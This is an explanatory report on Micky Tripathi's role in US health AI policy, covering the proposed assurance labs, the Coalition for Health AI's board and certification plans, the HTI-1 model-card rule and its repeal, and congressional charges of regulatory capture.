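# Micky Tripathi on health AI assurance labs and the Coalition for Health AI

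## Assurance labs, the Coalition for Health AI and Tripathi's office

Micky Tripathi was the US government's top official for health information technology from January 2021 to January 2025 and, from July 2024, also acting chief AI officer of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). During those years, hospitals were adopting many AI tools that no federal agency had tested. Tripathi supported a proposal to have independent laboratories, called assurance labs, test them. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a private non-profit whose members include Microsoft, Google and the Mayo Clinic, planned to certify such labs. Tripathi held a non-voting seat on its board for four months of 2024. House Republicans called the scheme regulatory capture, objecting that it would give large companies a say over which of their smaller competitors could reach the market.

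### What an assurance lab would check

An assurance lab is an organisation, independent of an AI tool's developer, that tests the tool against agreed criteria. CHAI calls it a "quality assurance lab", and CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* lists its tasks. The lab would measure the model's accuracy overall and for separate groups of patients, since a good average can hide poor accuracy for some of them. Before anyone relied on the tool, the lab would simulate it inside a hospital's workflow and find out whether doctors and nurses could use it. Monitoring would continue once the tool was in service, because models drift, losing accuracy as patients, equipment and clinical habits change.

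An AI tool that tests well at one hospital may work less well at another, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer builds a tool that scans patients' records for early signs of sepsis, an extreme response to infection that can kill within hours. At the large city hospital where it is developed, 100 of every 1,000 ward patients develop sepsis. The tool catches 80 of them and raises false alarms for 90 of the other 900, so nearly half of its 170 alarms are real. A small community hospital then buys the tool, but only 20 of every 1,000 patients there develop sepsis. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the tool catches 16 cases and raises 98 false alarms. Only about one alarm in seven is real, and the nurses soon start ignoring the alarms.

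That example is mild because only the mix of patients differs. Suppose the model also relies heavily on whether a doctor has ordered a particular blood test. At the first hospital, doctors order the test when they are already worried about a patient. The second hospital gives it to every patient on admission, so the model's false-alarm rate rises there. The average can also mislead within the first hospital. If the tool catches 80 of 100 cases, it might catch 68 of 80 in one group of patients and 12 of 20 in another. The tool can also get worse without any change to its software if that hospital later buys a new blood analyser that gives slightly higher readings.

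Tripathi (2023) listed much the same causes in testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee: local differences in patients, shifts in the data over time, and changes in how staff behave and record things. He told the members that even a well-designed model could fail for these reasons. CHAI's *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare* (2023), published earlier that year, cites a review of 415 published models for reading COVID-19 chest scans, none of which met its intended purpose, and another of 232 COVID-19 algorithms, all with a high or unclear risk of bias. Those were research models built in a hurry during the pandemic, so they are better evidence of how easily people build bad models than of how often the tools sold to hospitals fail.

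CHAI planned to certify the labs rather than test tools itself. It would use ISO 17025, an international standard for the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories, and the labs would publish their results. Developers could use a lab to show that their product worked, and small or rural hospitals could use one if they had no data scientists. The certification programme was to start with labs that test tools before deployment, and checks for drift would come later. A lab's test on other patients would give the community hospital in the example only partial evidence about how a tool would work on its own patients. CHAI described the labs as a complement to local checks, not a substitute. At a meeting in October 2024, some of its members doubted that certifying a lab once was the best way to judge potential harm when hospitals differ so much. The plan for certified labs has since ended.

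### What the FDA reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the obvious candidate for the job, since it already reviews AI that counts as a medical device. According to Tripathi, the agency had authorised more than 690 such devices by December 2023, including software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy and software that detects diabetic eye disease.

Much health AI is not legally a medical device. Programs that draft doctors' notes or schedule appointments normally fall outside the definition, and the FDA leaves many newer tools, such as chatbots, entirely unregulated. Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) points out that many of the decision-support tools in hospital record software also escape device review. Testing all of these tools is up to the companies that sell them and the hospitals that buy them.

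*The government can’t ensure artificial intelligence is safe*, an article from the last weeks of the Biden administration, reports that FDA commissioner Robert Califf said the agency could not monitor all advanced AI tools without doubling its staff. The article adds that it would be hard to persuade Congress to support this. It only paraphrases Califf and gives no head count, so his remark should not be treated as a costed estimate. But it does explain why officials who might have preferred a public inspector were willing to consider private ones.

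### The Coalition for Health AI

CHAI grew out of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, and the Mayo Clinic. Brian Anderson, a family doctor who became MITRE's chief digital health physician, had organised coalitions of companies and hospitals during the pandemic. As the pandemic waned, he approached his mentor John Halamka, the head of Mayo's technology arm, and they gathered academics and companies to write guidelines for medical AI. Anderson also invited government officials, including Tripathi, to the meetings.

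Accounts date CHAI's founding to either 2021 or 2022, probably because some count from Anderson's first conversations and others from the start of organised work. The blueprint of April 2023 summarises "a year of work", which fits a 2022 start for the organised work. In autumn 2022 the White House published its template for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for independent evaluation of models. Anderson recalled that health systems and technology companies then came to CHAI.

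Federal officials observed CHAI's work well before any of them joined its board. The CHAI blueprint lists observers from six federal bodies, including the FDA and Tripathi's office, and a steering committee with leaders from Google, Microsoft, Mayo, Duke and Stanford. The blueprint's chapter on next steps begins with setting up assurance labs, an idea that CHAI's leaders developed in a December 2023 proposal in the medical journal *JAMA*.

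By then the coalition was too much work for Anderson to run in his spare time. He hoped that MITRE would run it, but MITRE declined, citing possible conflicts with its duty to represent the government's interests. So in March 2024 Anderson left to become CHAI's first chief executive, and CHAI relaunched as a non-profit with a board of its own. Two serving federal officials took seats on the board within a few months of MITRE's refusal.

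On 4 March, CHAI (2024) announced a board with seven voting members, chaired by Halamka. Three were Michael Pencina of Duke, Nigam Shah of Stanford and Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins, who was also founder and president of a company, Bayesian Health. The others were Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft, Morgan Cheatham, a vice president at the venture capital firm Bessemer, and Jennifer Goldsack, who ran the Digital Medicine Society. Tripathi and Troy Tazbaz, who directed the FDA's digital health centre, were "federal liaisons" without votes. Two Google executives co-chaired advisory boards below the main board, one for industry, with Horvitz, and the other for patients and communities. As might be expected in an industry coalition, three of the seven voters had a direct business interest in technology companies, which is relevant to what critics later said about it.

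Counts of CHAI's membership are inconsistent. *The government can't ensure artificial intelligence is safe* gives 1,500 member organisations at the end of 2023 and nearly 3,000 at the turn of 2025, but CHAI's own announcement in March 2024 gave "over 1300". At that time, anyone interested could join and CHAI planned to charge dues but did not yet do so, so the early totals are a poor measure of commitment.

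When CHAI introduced annual fees, they ranged from $5,000 for small companies to $250,000 for larger firms. CHAI had said that dues would buy access to its publications, its conference and its guide to and registry of assurance labs. The lower fees help start-ups, but a single large member can bring in as much money as fifty small ones. Anderson said that CHAI neither lobbies nor sets standards.

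### Tripathi's office and its powers

Tripathi worked in health information technology for more than 20 years before joining the government, where he ran the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS. ONC's main means of influence is a certification programme for electronic health records, the software in which hospitals and doctors keep their patients' charts. ONC does not approve AI tools.

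The programme is still voluntary, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), but a developer who stays out gives up most of the market, because hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. Tripathi told Congress in 2023 that 97% of hospitals and almost 80% of outpatient practices used certified products. ONC can therefore reach nearly every hospital in the country by attaching a condition to certification, without ordering hospitals to do anything.

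In 2023 Tripathi's office applied that power to AI. Its transparency rule, HTI-1, took effect for AI in January 2025 and covered predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified software. Developers had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each tool. Nonalgorithmic summarises these as covering who built the tool and who paid for it, what it is for and for which patients, its known risks, the data behind it, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and who will maintain it. People usually call the result a model card and often compare it to a nutrition label. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. CHAI designed a model card to help companies comply.

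The rule required developers to disclose test results but not to get their products approved. It set no minimum accuracy, so a sepsis predictor that missed half its cases could stay in certified software as long as the developer let users see the figures. It also didn't require anyone other than the developer to produce those figures. A private assurance lab would have tested the products independently, giving buyers some reason to believe the results that the government made companies disclose.

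The Trump administration has decided to repeal the AI part of the rule. In December 2025 the office proposed to "fully remove" the model card requirements as part of a wider cut that would have eliminated 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule, HTI-5, makes fewer cuts overall. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it removes 14 criteria and revises seven. It still removes both the source attributes and the risk-management duties, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). HHS published the rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. As of early December 2026, the 31 attributes remain in the rule.

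ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, and some replied that the cards were mainly for the committees that decide what a hospital buys, not for doctors at the bedside. That seems right, and the appeal to the FDA is the weakest of ONC's three reasons, because the FDA does not review many of the tools in question. A hospital that wants the information after December will have to require it in the contract.

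Tripathi's remit grew in July 2024, when HHS reorganised its technology offices. ONC became the Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy and Office of the National Coordinator, or ASTP/ONC, and Tripathi took the new title and became acting chief AI officer. According to Wicklund (2024), in *HHS Reorganizes ONC to Highlight AI, Cybersecurity Governance*, the chief AI officer sets the department's AI policy and strategy, governs its own use of AI, coordinates its approach to AI across health and human services, and supports safe use throughout the department.

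These powers were for coordination and did not allow Tripathi to license a lab or keep a product off the market. But HHS also contains the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare, so whoever shapes AI strategy for the whole department has influence well beyond record software. Tripathi had left CHAI's board a few weeks before the change. HHS has since reversed the change. HHS (2026) announced on 31 March that the office would go back to being called ONC, and the chief AI officer now answers to the department's chief information officer, as MeriTalk's *HHS Restores OCIO Oversight of CTO, CAIO, and CDO Roles* explains.

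### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain, for instance by keeping out their competitors. It can happen without bribery, because regulators depend on an industry for expertise and the firms with the most at stake send people to every meeting. An expensive requirement can even benefit a large company, which can afford to comply while a start-up with a better product runs out of money.

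A health system or technology company that develops its own sepsis predictor might also run the assurance lab that grades a rival's. The damage is limited while hospitals remain free to ignore the grade. If hospitals, insurers or HHS began to require a certificate before purchase, the lab would in effect decide who may sell, without any legal authority to do so. CHAI's labs were a private scheme with no legal force, so the House Republicans who wrote to HHS officials in 2024 to warn of regulatory capture were predicting what such labs would become with government support.

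## What Tripathi said about the labs and the government's role

Whether the Republicans' prediction was reasonable depends on what the government meant to do with the labs. Tripathi never fully explained this in one place, and HHS still had no concrete plan in September 2024. But his statements between December 2023 and January 2025 fit a single view. Private bodies would work out how to test health AI, with hospitals as well as developers taking part. The government would bring these groups together and, once they agreed on the tests, use its existing powers to help ensure that AI tools worked. Tripathi stated the first part of this view himself. He said much less about the government's powers, and most of the detail on those comes from a departmental plan.

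### The testimony of December 2023

Tripathi appeared before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 13 December 2023, six weeks after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. HHS secretary Xavier Becerra had asked Tripathi to help coordinate the department's work on AI, including its duties under the order. One of those duties was to write a strategic plan, and Tripathi told the committee that HHS intended to do so within a year.

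In his written statement, Tripathi listed five priorities for HHS. The second was to improve quality and safety through "assurance standards and quality management processes", and he said HHS intended to develop a comprehensive approach to quality assurance in the next 12 to 18 months. That meant between December 2024 and June 2025, so a new president could easily take office before the approach was ready.

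Assurance labs appeared only once, under another priority, public education and partnerships. HHS would "evaluate the need for" a lab project to test algorithms, which committed it to very little. Tripathi also said that HHS was reviewing how AI fit into existing regulation and where the department might need new legal authority. At that point labs were one option among several, and he had not ruled out ordinary regulation.

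### The *JAMA* proposal

A week later, on 20 December, *JAMA* published a much firmer proposal online, *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, by Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024). Tripathi was the sixth of its nine authors, and Tazbaz of the FDA was the fifth. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* attributes the article to CHAI's leadership. That is mostly right, since the authors included Anderson and four of the board's future voting members, but it omits that two of the nine were serving federal officials.

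The article had nine authors, so nobody can attribute a particular sentence to Tripathi, but he put his name to its conclusion that the country needed a public-private partnership to support a network of labs. A week earlier, he had told Congress only that HHS would consider whether a lab project was needed. Journals take weeks to prepare an article, so he had almost certainly agreed to the stronger position before he testified. Most likely, he gave Congress the department's position and expressed his own in the article.

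The article was mainly about AI that no regulator reviews, such as tools for detecting disease early, automating billing, scheduling appointments and tracking outbreaks. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the article counted more than 200 existing recommendations on how to report a model's performance or describe its data. But each study of a model used its own criteria, so a hospital choosing between two products could not easily compare them. The labs were supposed to apply shared criteria to all such products.

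Both private and public bodies could run labs. Shah and colleagues preferred a network to a single national organisation because there were so many different models, testing had to reflect local conditions, and someone had to keep monitoring the models after hospitals adopted them. They suggested starting with a few labs that would try different approaches.

The tests were essentially those that CHAI later planned for its labs. One of them, the simulation of a tool inside a hospital's workflow, would account for how much work the staff could handle. In the earlier sepsis example, the tool at the community hospital raises 114 alarms for every 1,000 patients and correctly flags 16 of the 20 who have sepsis. If the nurses have time to answer only half of the alarms and cannot tell which are real, they will reach about 8 of the 20, a shortfall that an accuracy test alone would not show.

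Labs would need patient records from several kinds of hospital, since the aim was to manage models across the populations and sites that used them. Large academic hospitals are an obvious source, but many also build AI, so a developer might hesitate to give its model to a lab at one. Fierce Healthcare names intellectual property as a particular problem for these labs.

The labs would share their performance reports widely. The article also raised the idea of a public national registry of tested tools. A small hospital could then look up a product it could not afford to test.

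Labs could also help developers fix problems such as bias, although a lab that has helped repair a model has some interest in passing it afterwards. They could also offer "services supporting federal regulation", according to the article as quoted in Applied Clinical Trials. So two federal officials had signed a proposal in which private labs might do work for regulators, three months before either joined CHAI's board.

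The article also discussed labs run by the federal government, companies or individual health systems. In *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, Halamka, CHAI's future chairman, and Cerrato (2024) described problems with two of these arrangements. If every health system built its own lab, smaller hospitals would be at a disadvantage because they lack the resources of large academic centres. They called commercial labs run by large AI developers "not an ideal situation for ethical reasons".

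### The seat on CHAI's board

Tripathi joined CHAI's board as a federal liaison in March 2024. He could follow CHAI's plans but not vote on them, which suited him because he wanted the private sector to lead. Pencina later told Fierce Healthcare that both officials had obtained the appropriate federal approval. FDA commissioner Robert Califf spoke in support of CHAI's goals at its launch, saying the issue was "too large to be contained within the FDA". Tripathi's presence on the board was therefore in line with the administration's approach and not a private venture.

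Both officials left in early July. Tripathi told Fierce Healthcare by email on 8 July that he was now chief AI officer and co-chair of the department's AI task force. He said he formally worked across all of HHS's agencies, which put him in "situations that could present conflicts", and that leaving was "not a reflection at all on CHAI" or its work. HHS had not yet announced the reorganisation that would add to his responsibilities later that month.

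The FDA gave a different reason for Tazbaz's departure. A spokesperson said there was "no longer a need to engage at that level" and did not mention a conflict of interest. The FDA had worked with CHAI on standards and best practices and would continue to contribute to them.

Neither explanation mentioned the letter that House Republicans had sent to the FDA on 18 June, less than three weeks earlier. Healthcare Dive noted how close together the events were. Tripathi's reason is good, because an official who coordinates AI policy across the FDA and Medicare should not sit on the board of a group that hopes to test AI products. But it applied almost as well in March, since he had been helping to coordinate HHS's AI work since at least December. The new posts only made the conflict more obvious. The letter probably affected the timing, although there is no direct evidence of this.

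### The remarks of September 2024

Tripathi still supported labs after leaving the board. In September 2024, two HHS leaders spoke about the labs on consecutive days, and their remarks differed.

Deputy Secretary Andrea Palm spoke first, on 17 September, at Health Datapalooza, a conference in Washington. She said that HHS would release an AI strategy by January and work on an AI safety plan with assurance labs, according to the POLITICO newsletter *The AI assurance labs are coming*, by Schumaker, King and colleagues (2024). Fierce Healthcare later described this as an announcement that the administration would launch a national network of labs. POLITICO's report, written the next day, is safer to rely on, and it describes a less definite plan. Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare at the time that he did not know what the announcement meant, which suggests that HHS had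 not worked out the details with him.

At a POLITICO event in Washington on 18 September, Tripathi said that HHS was thinking through what industry and government should each do, and how they could fill policy gaps together. Schumaker and colleagues report that HHS wanted to eventually use federal policy to give the public confidence in AI tools. Tripathi called assurance labs "a key part" of that effort. The labs would vet tools outside the FDA's remit and would not replace its reviews of medical devices.

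Tripathi left open whether the labs would be private, run as public-private partnerships, or certified by the government. These arrangements would give the government very different amounts of control. With private labs, officials could only choose whether to rely on the results. With certification, the government could exclude a lab that had a conflict of interest, but its approval would also give the labs it certified more influence over the market.

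*Welcome to the global 'AI sovereignty' race* (Mui, 2024), another POLITICO newsletter, reported that HHS had no concrete plan yet. Tripathi said this was largely because the industry was unsure how to evaluate the products. "How do you even determine what an assurance lab does?" he asked, then raised the question of criteria and metrics. He was waiting for developers and purchasers to agree on what the vetting should include.

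A good argument for waiting is that if HHS had written detailed tests in 2024, it would have had to choose among hundreds of competing recommendations with little evidence about which tests predict success in a hospital. Undoing a bad choice would have taken months or years because it would have meant changing a federal rule. Private groups can revise a test much faster. Including purchasers also provides a check on developers. A company might prefer to advertise that its sepsis predictor catches 80% of cases, but the hospital that buys it will ask how many false alarms its nurses must answer.

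The check is weaker where the purchaser also builds AI, as Mayo does. The agreement Tripathi described also did not include patients. At the same event, Andrea Downing, president of the Light Collective, a patients' advocacy group, cited a study in which 74% of respondents thought the government needed to regulate AI. Tripathi's approach left the first draft of the tests to companies and hospitals, though it did not exclude regulation.

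Tripathi named three private efforts that HHS was following: CHAI; VALID AI, which began at the University of California, Davis; and the Health AI Partnership, based at Duke. He was careful not to endorse any of them. This put some distance between HHS and CHAI, the only one of the three on whose board he had served. The groups were not entirely separate, since Pencina, a CHAI founder, was also at Duke.

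Tripathi had raised the question of how to divide work between government and industry before. In 2021, his first year in office, he told a health technology conference that his main question was the right balance between regulation and the market, according to Healthcare Innovation's *At HIMSS21, Micky Tripathi Outlines—and Explains—ONC's Top Policy Priorities*.

In October, CHAI said it would certify labs by specialty, such as medical images or bias detection, and require them to be free of conflicts of interest, according to *AI self-regulation comes into view*, by Reader, Schumaker and colleagues (2024). But the agreement Tripathi was waiting for had not been reached. At CHAI's meeting that month, members were still asking who the labs' main customers would be and who would pay for the testing.

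### The strategic plan of January 2025

HHS published its AI strategy on 10 January 2025, ten days before Biden left office. Tripathi had co-chaired the task force responsible for it, according to The Health 202's *A conversation about the HHS plan on AI in health care*. But many people across the department wrote it, so its wording is evidence of HHS's position and only indirect evidence of Tripathi's. Palm signed the opening letter, which called for a "whole-of-nation approach" in partnership with industry and others but did not mention labs.

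In the healthcare delivery chapter of its *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), HHS wrote that it "anticipates the need for a public/private approach" to quality assurance because AI tools are numerous and varied and local conditions need to be taken into account. Both reasons had appeared in the *JAMA* article, which HHS cited in a footnote to the sentence. The co-chair of HHS's own task force had helped write that article, so the footnote adds no independent support for the reasons, though they may still be right.

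HHS then cautiously raised the possibility of regulation. It "may consider whether there are areas where rulemaking may be appropriate", for example to support nationwide public-private approaches to validating AI. Elsewhere in the chapter, it said it would explore using federal programmes and incentives to encourage hospitals and insurers to undergo independent audits by "certified entities free from conflict of interest". It would also explore whether programmes such as Medicare could require or encourage these organisations to govern their own AI properly, perhaps through internal committees that reviewed every use.

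These incentives could have affected developers indirectly. Suppose Medicare paid hospitals slightly more if an outside auditor had checked their AI tools. A small hospital with 20 tools could not afford 20 audits, so it would ask each vendor for a certificate. No law would require a certificate, but a start-up without one would lose sales. HHS did not propose this scheme, but the plan did not rule out incentives like it.

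HHS also argued that testing could encourage the use of AI, because doctors and hospitals were reluctant to adopt new tools without knowing whether an appropriate body had vetted them. The department promised to balance any monitoring it required against the risk. On that principle, a program that predicts missed appointments should face lighter checks than one that warns of sepsis.

In the plan's passage on outside evaluation, HHS listed CHAI as one example of industry activity, alongside the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Network, a group of health care providers, but did not choose CHAI to run the labs. HHS credited CHAI with a model card that matched the 2023 transparency rule, and proposed to work with industry on standard metrics for such cards. This was Tripathi's approach on a small scale, since the government had required disclosure and private groups would help settle the details.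 HHS also pointed to a public alternative, a virtual testing lab that the FDA and the Department of Veterans Affairs had announced in October 2024.

HHS stated in the plan that the document created no rights or obligations for the public, and AHA (2025), the American Hospital Association's news service, told readers to expect no immediate regulatory impact. Tripathi left office on 20 January and later took a post at the Mayo Clinic. In his farewell post, ASTP's *Passing the Baton*, he counted "broader and deeper collaborations with our private industry partners" as part of his four years' work.

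## The Republican charge of regulatory capture and the replies to it

Within days of CHAI's launch in March 2024, start-ups and their investors objected to Tripathi's plan to let companies and hospitals work out the first tests. Republican members of the House made much the same argument at a hearing in May, in a letter to the FDA in June and in a letter to Tripathi in November. They objected to the organisations that would do the testing, not to outside testing itself.

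### The complaint from start-ups

Reader (2024) reported on 11 March that start-ups and investors, who had no part in planning the labs, thought the labs could unfairly benefit whoever ran them. Halamka, CHAI's chairman, expected major universities to host most of the labs. Many universities build AI or develop it with large technology companies. Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that several of the organisations due to review products ran AI incubators. Products from those incubators might compete with the ones under review.

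Punit Soni, the founder of Suki AI, which makes software to reduce doctors' paperwork, warned of regulatory capture by large companies. Yoo and Soni both had money at stake, since Yoo's firm backs start-ups and Soni runs one. But their financial interests have no bearing on the factual question of whether a reviewer also sells AI.

Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, replied that small companies that want a say in the standards should join. About 1,800 organisations had already joined, including more than 600 health systems, and he said CHAI would be a failure if only universities and big technology companies led it. This answers the complaint about who writes the standards, but it does much less for a start-up that joins and helps to write a good test, yet still has to send its product to a competitor's lab.

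### The hearing of May 2024

On 22 May the health subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee questioned three FDA directors, mainly about drugs, devices and laboratory tests. Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican and a doctor, asked whether the agency would outsource certification to CHAI. She said CHAI was not a diverse body. Google and Microsoft were founding members, and some of its leaders worked for the Mayo Clinic, which by her count had more than 200 AI deployments. "It does not pass the smell test," she said, and she saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture".

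Jeff Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, answered that his staff dealt with CHAI as a federal liaison, as they did with other AI coalitions, and did not use it to review applications. Fox reports in *House Health Subcommittee grills FDA leaders over med device missteps* that he had also told CHAI to include more medical device companies. He said the FDA might consider CHAI's work, but "they don't work for us, and we don't work for them".

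That answer was clear about the present, but earlier in the hearing Shuren had told members that the number of AI products would "skyrocket" and that the FDA would never have the resources to review them all. He wanted a system of third-party certification and said it would need help from Congress. Such a system would need certifiers, and CHAI was already planning a network of labs. Fierce Healthcare reported that FDA commissioner Robert Califf had said at CHAI's launch that the agency would look to the coalition for an approach to regulating generative AI. Miller-Meeks had good reason to ask about CHAI's future role, and Shuren did not rule one out.

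### The letters of June and November

On 18 June Miller-Meeks wrote to Shuren with three other Republicans: Jay Obernolte of California, who chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI; Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the health subcommittee; and Dan Crenshaw of Texas. They called themselves "ardent supporters of the use of third-party expertise for regulatory review", but objected that CHAI's members included Microsoft, Google and large health systems, all of which had businesses that incubated AI. *Lawmakers blast FDA for relationship to AI advocacy group* (Aguilar, 2024) reported their view that the FDA's partnership with CHAI would create a "clear conflict of interest" in setting standards.

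They also warned against "outsourcing FDA equities", meaning the agency's responsibilities, to a group that did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. They asked what role the FDA played in the labs, and how the labs' work differed from the agency's power to approve devices. Later that month, the FDA told Fierce Healthcare that it regularly worked with industry groups, and its website listed six such partnerships in digital health.

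In November the same four lawmakers wrote to Tripathi, who had left CHAI's board but still supported assurance labs. According to *GOP's AI vibe shift* (Leonard, Payne and Schumaker, 2024), they asked HHS to stop any plans for "government-administered assurance labs" and to "walk back support" for CHAI's model, in which the labs would be private. HHS had not chosen between the two schemes, so the lawmakers opposed both.

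The letter contained eleven questions, with answers due by 20 December. The lawmakers asked what the July reorganisation of Tripathi's office was for and what legal authority the office had over AI. They worried that agencies with overlapping duties would confuse the companies they regulated. Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* quotes them as "particularly troubled" by the prospect of fee-based labs "comprised of companies that compete". They also asked how HHS would stop developer-run labs from controlling market access.

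In one question, the lawmakers noted that Tripathi had been a "board observer" at CHAI and asked how putting CHAI "directly in control of market entry" was not a significant conflict of interest. HHS had not decided to give CHAI that control, but the lawmakers were right to ask about Tripathi's relationship with CHAI, which continued after he left the board. In November, he attended a presentation that Anderson gave on Capitol Hill, and Jeff Smith, one of Tripathi's deputies, praised CHAI's model card as a way to comply with the office's transparency rule.

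A spokesperson for Tripathi's office told Healthcare IT News that it could not comment on the letter. HHS and CHAI did not respond to POLITICO. Tripathi does not appear to have answered the eleven questions in public before he left office on 20 January, a month after the deadline. HHS did not withdraw its support. In its strategic plan, published three weeks after the deadline, it still anticipated a public and private approach to testing.

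POLITICO's profile of Anderson, *The government can’t ensure artificial intelligence is safe*, mentions three letters from Obernolte to senior Biden officials, all co-signed by Guthrie. It describes the June and November letters but gives no date or addressee for the other, and no third letter seems to be public.

### The argument step by step

The lawmakers and the start-ups did not set out their case as a formal argument, but it amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

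1. Large technology companies and hospital systems that build AI have a leading role in CHAI.
2. CHAI certifies the labs, and organisations that build AI run some of them.
3. The labs charge fees, which small companies find harder to pay.
4. Hospitals will come to expect a lab's approval, so the labs will in effect decide which products can enter the market.
5. Therefore established companies will be able to hold back their newer rivals.

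The conclusion depends heavily on the premise about market entry, because if that premise is false, hospitals could ignore a biased or expensive lab. CHAI and its supporters replied to each premise, and some replies were much better than others.

### Who controlled CHAI

Pencina, CHAI's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the lawmakers' statement about small businesses was false. He said large technology companies had one of the seven votes on the board. He later said that a third of CHAI's members were academic, a third commercial, and a third non-profit health systems and advocacy groups, with "hundreds of startup members".

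The count of one vote in seven is correct, since Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was the only voting member from a large technology company. But the lawmakers had also objected to large health systems. Three other voters came from Mayo, Duke and Stanford, which a source described to Fierce Healthcare as some of the most prolific developers of health algorithms. If they are counted too, people from organisations that build a lot of AI held four of the seven votes.

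Pencina had a better point about small companies. The board included Suchi Saria, who had founded an AI company, and Morgan Cheatham, who worked for a venture capital firm, and both knew the interests of start-ups. But the lawmakers had complained that CHAI did not ensure small businesses a place, and CHAI did not describe either seat as one for small business when it announced the board.

Anderson was still answering this criticism in 2025, when he told Gizmodo that start-ups made up 700 of CHAI's 3,000 members and that each company, whatever its size, got only one seat in a working group. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* also reports two facts that weaken his reply: researchers from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle led working groups, and the founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had guaranteed seats on an advisory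 board that reported to the directors.

### Conflicts of interest in the labs

By the start of 2025 CHAI was certifying its first seven labs: five run by start-ups, one by UMass Memorial Medical Center and one by Mayo Clinic Platform, the technology arm of the Mayo Clinic. CHAI had denied that its biggest members would validate the products of smaller competitors. The list supports that denial for the big technology companies, since it includes neither Google nor Microsoft.

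Mayo is a harder case because Halamka was both chairman of CHAI's board and president of Mayo Clinic Platform. In March 2024, he said Mayo already had an assurance lab, which tested commercial algorithms as well as Mayo's own. Mayo was also among the founding health systems that pledged $1.25 million to CHAI, according to an agreement that Fierce Healthcare obtained. CHAI would therefore have been judging the impartiality of a lab run by its chairman's employer, which was also helping to fund CHAI. There is no evidence that Mayo's lab treated anyone unfairly, but the arrangement is close to the one the lawmakers described.

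A lab with a rival product could do damage without falsifying anything. The sepsis tool in the earlier example had a far higher share of false alarms at the community hospital than at the city hospital. A lab that sells its own sepsis tool could test the newcomer's tool on the community hospital's records and its own on the city hospital's. The numbers in both reports would be accurate, but a hospital comparing them would probably buy the wrong product.

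CHAI's main answer was the draft certification rules it released in October 2024, which it wrote with the ANSI National Accreditation Board and based on ISO 17025. Reports differ on what the draft required for conflicts of interest. Healthcare Innovation's *Coalition Proposes ‘Nutrition Label’ for Health AI* lists mandatory disclosure of conflicts between labs and developers, along with protection of data and intellectual property. Healthcare Dive reports that labs would have to show they had no conflicts.

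A disclosure rule would let a hospital that sells a sepsis tool test a competitor's as long as it admitted the connection, while a ban would prevent this. CHAI had apparently not settled the question, since members were still discussing it at the coalition's summit in Las Vegas that month. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* reports that a CHAI staff member pointed to manufacturing, where some labs both create and validate products but must make very detailed disclosures.

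Anderson later went further, telling POLITICO that the final rules might bar a lab from evaluating a model where it had "a commercial opportunity to benefit". If CHAI had adopted it, that rule would have met most of the lawmakers' objection to the labs. But a strict ban might have left too few good labs, because the hospitals with the most data and expertise are often the ones that build AI. A loose ban would have let a hospital test products that compete with something it planned to sell.

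The draft also had to address labs that were too lenient, since a developer who could choose among 30 labs would look for the easiest. Anderson expected members to ask for more standard tests and metrics to prevent this, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs*. He also wanted labs to be open about the quality of their test data. Common tests would also help with the sepsis problem, because a lab could no longer choose the patients that made a rival look worst.

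Disclosure rules do little to protect trade secrets. Companies and health systems at the summit worried about sharing intellectual property with a lab inside a competing institution. The draft required labs to protect that property, but a start-up might reasonably hesitate to rely on this requirement if the lab's owner was working on a similar product.

### Fees and market entry

Halamka told Reader that CHAI would charge membership dues on a sliding scale so that firms of different sizes had equitable access to the labs. Members at the summit had not agreed on who would pay for the tests themselves. They thought developers should pay for tests before an FDA review. One doctor said a hospital should pay for tests of a product it wanted to buy, or split the cost with the developer. Others noted that a developer who paid would probably raise the product's price to cover the cost, and might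 expect a stamp of approval in return.

If a lab charged $50,000 per test, a start-up with $1 million in annual revenue would spend 5% of its revenue on one test. If it updated its model four times a year and needed a new test each time, it would spend 20%. A company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% on the same four tests. These figures are invented, but any fixed charge takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue, and frequent updates add to the burden.

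Labs could also save start-ups money, which the critics tended to overlook. Hospitals already test products in their own ways before buying them, and one summit participant guessed that health systems together spend hundreds of millions of dollars evaluating the same technology. A start-up selling to 20 hospitals may have to satisfy 20 separate reviews, and a trusted lab report could replace part of each. Large companies need such a report less because buyers already know them. Whether labs help or hurt small companies depends on the price, how many hospitals accept the result, and whether the company trusts the lab.

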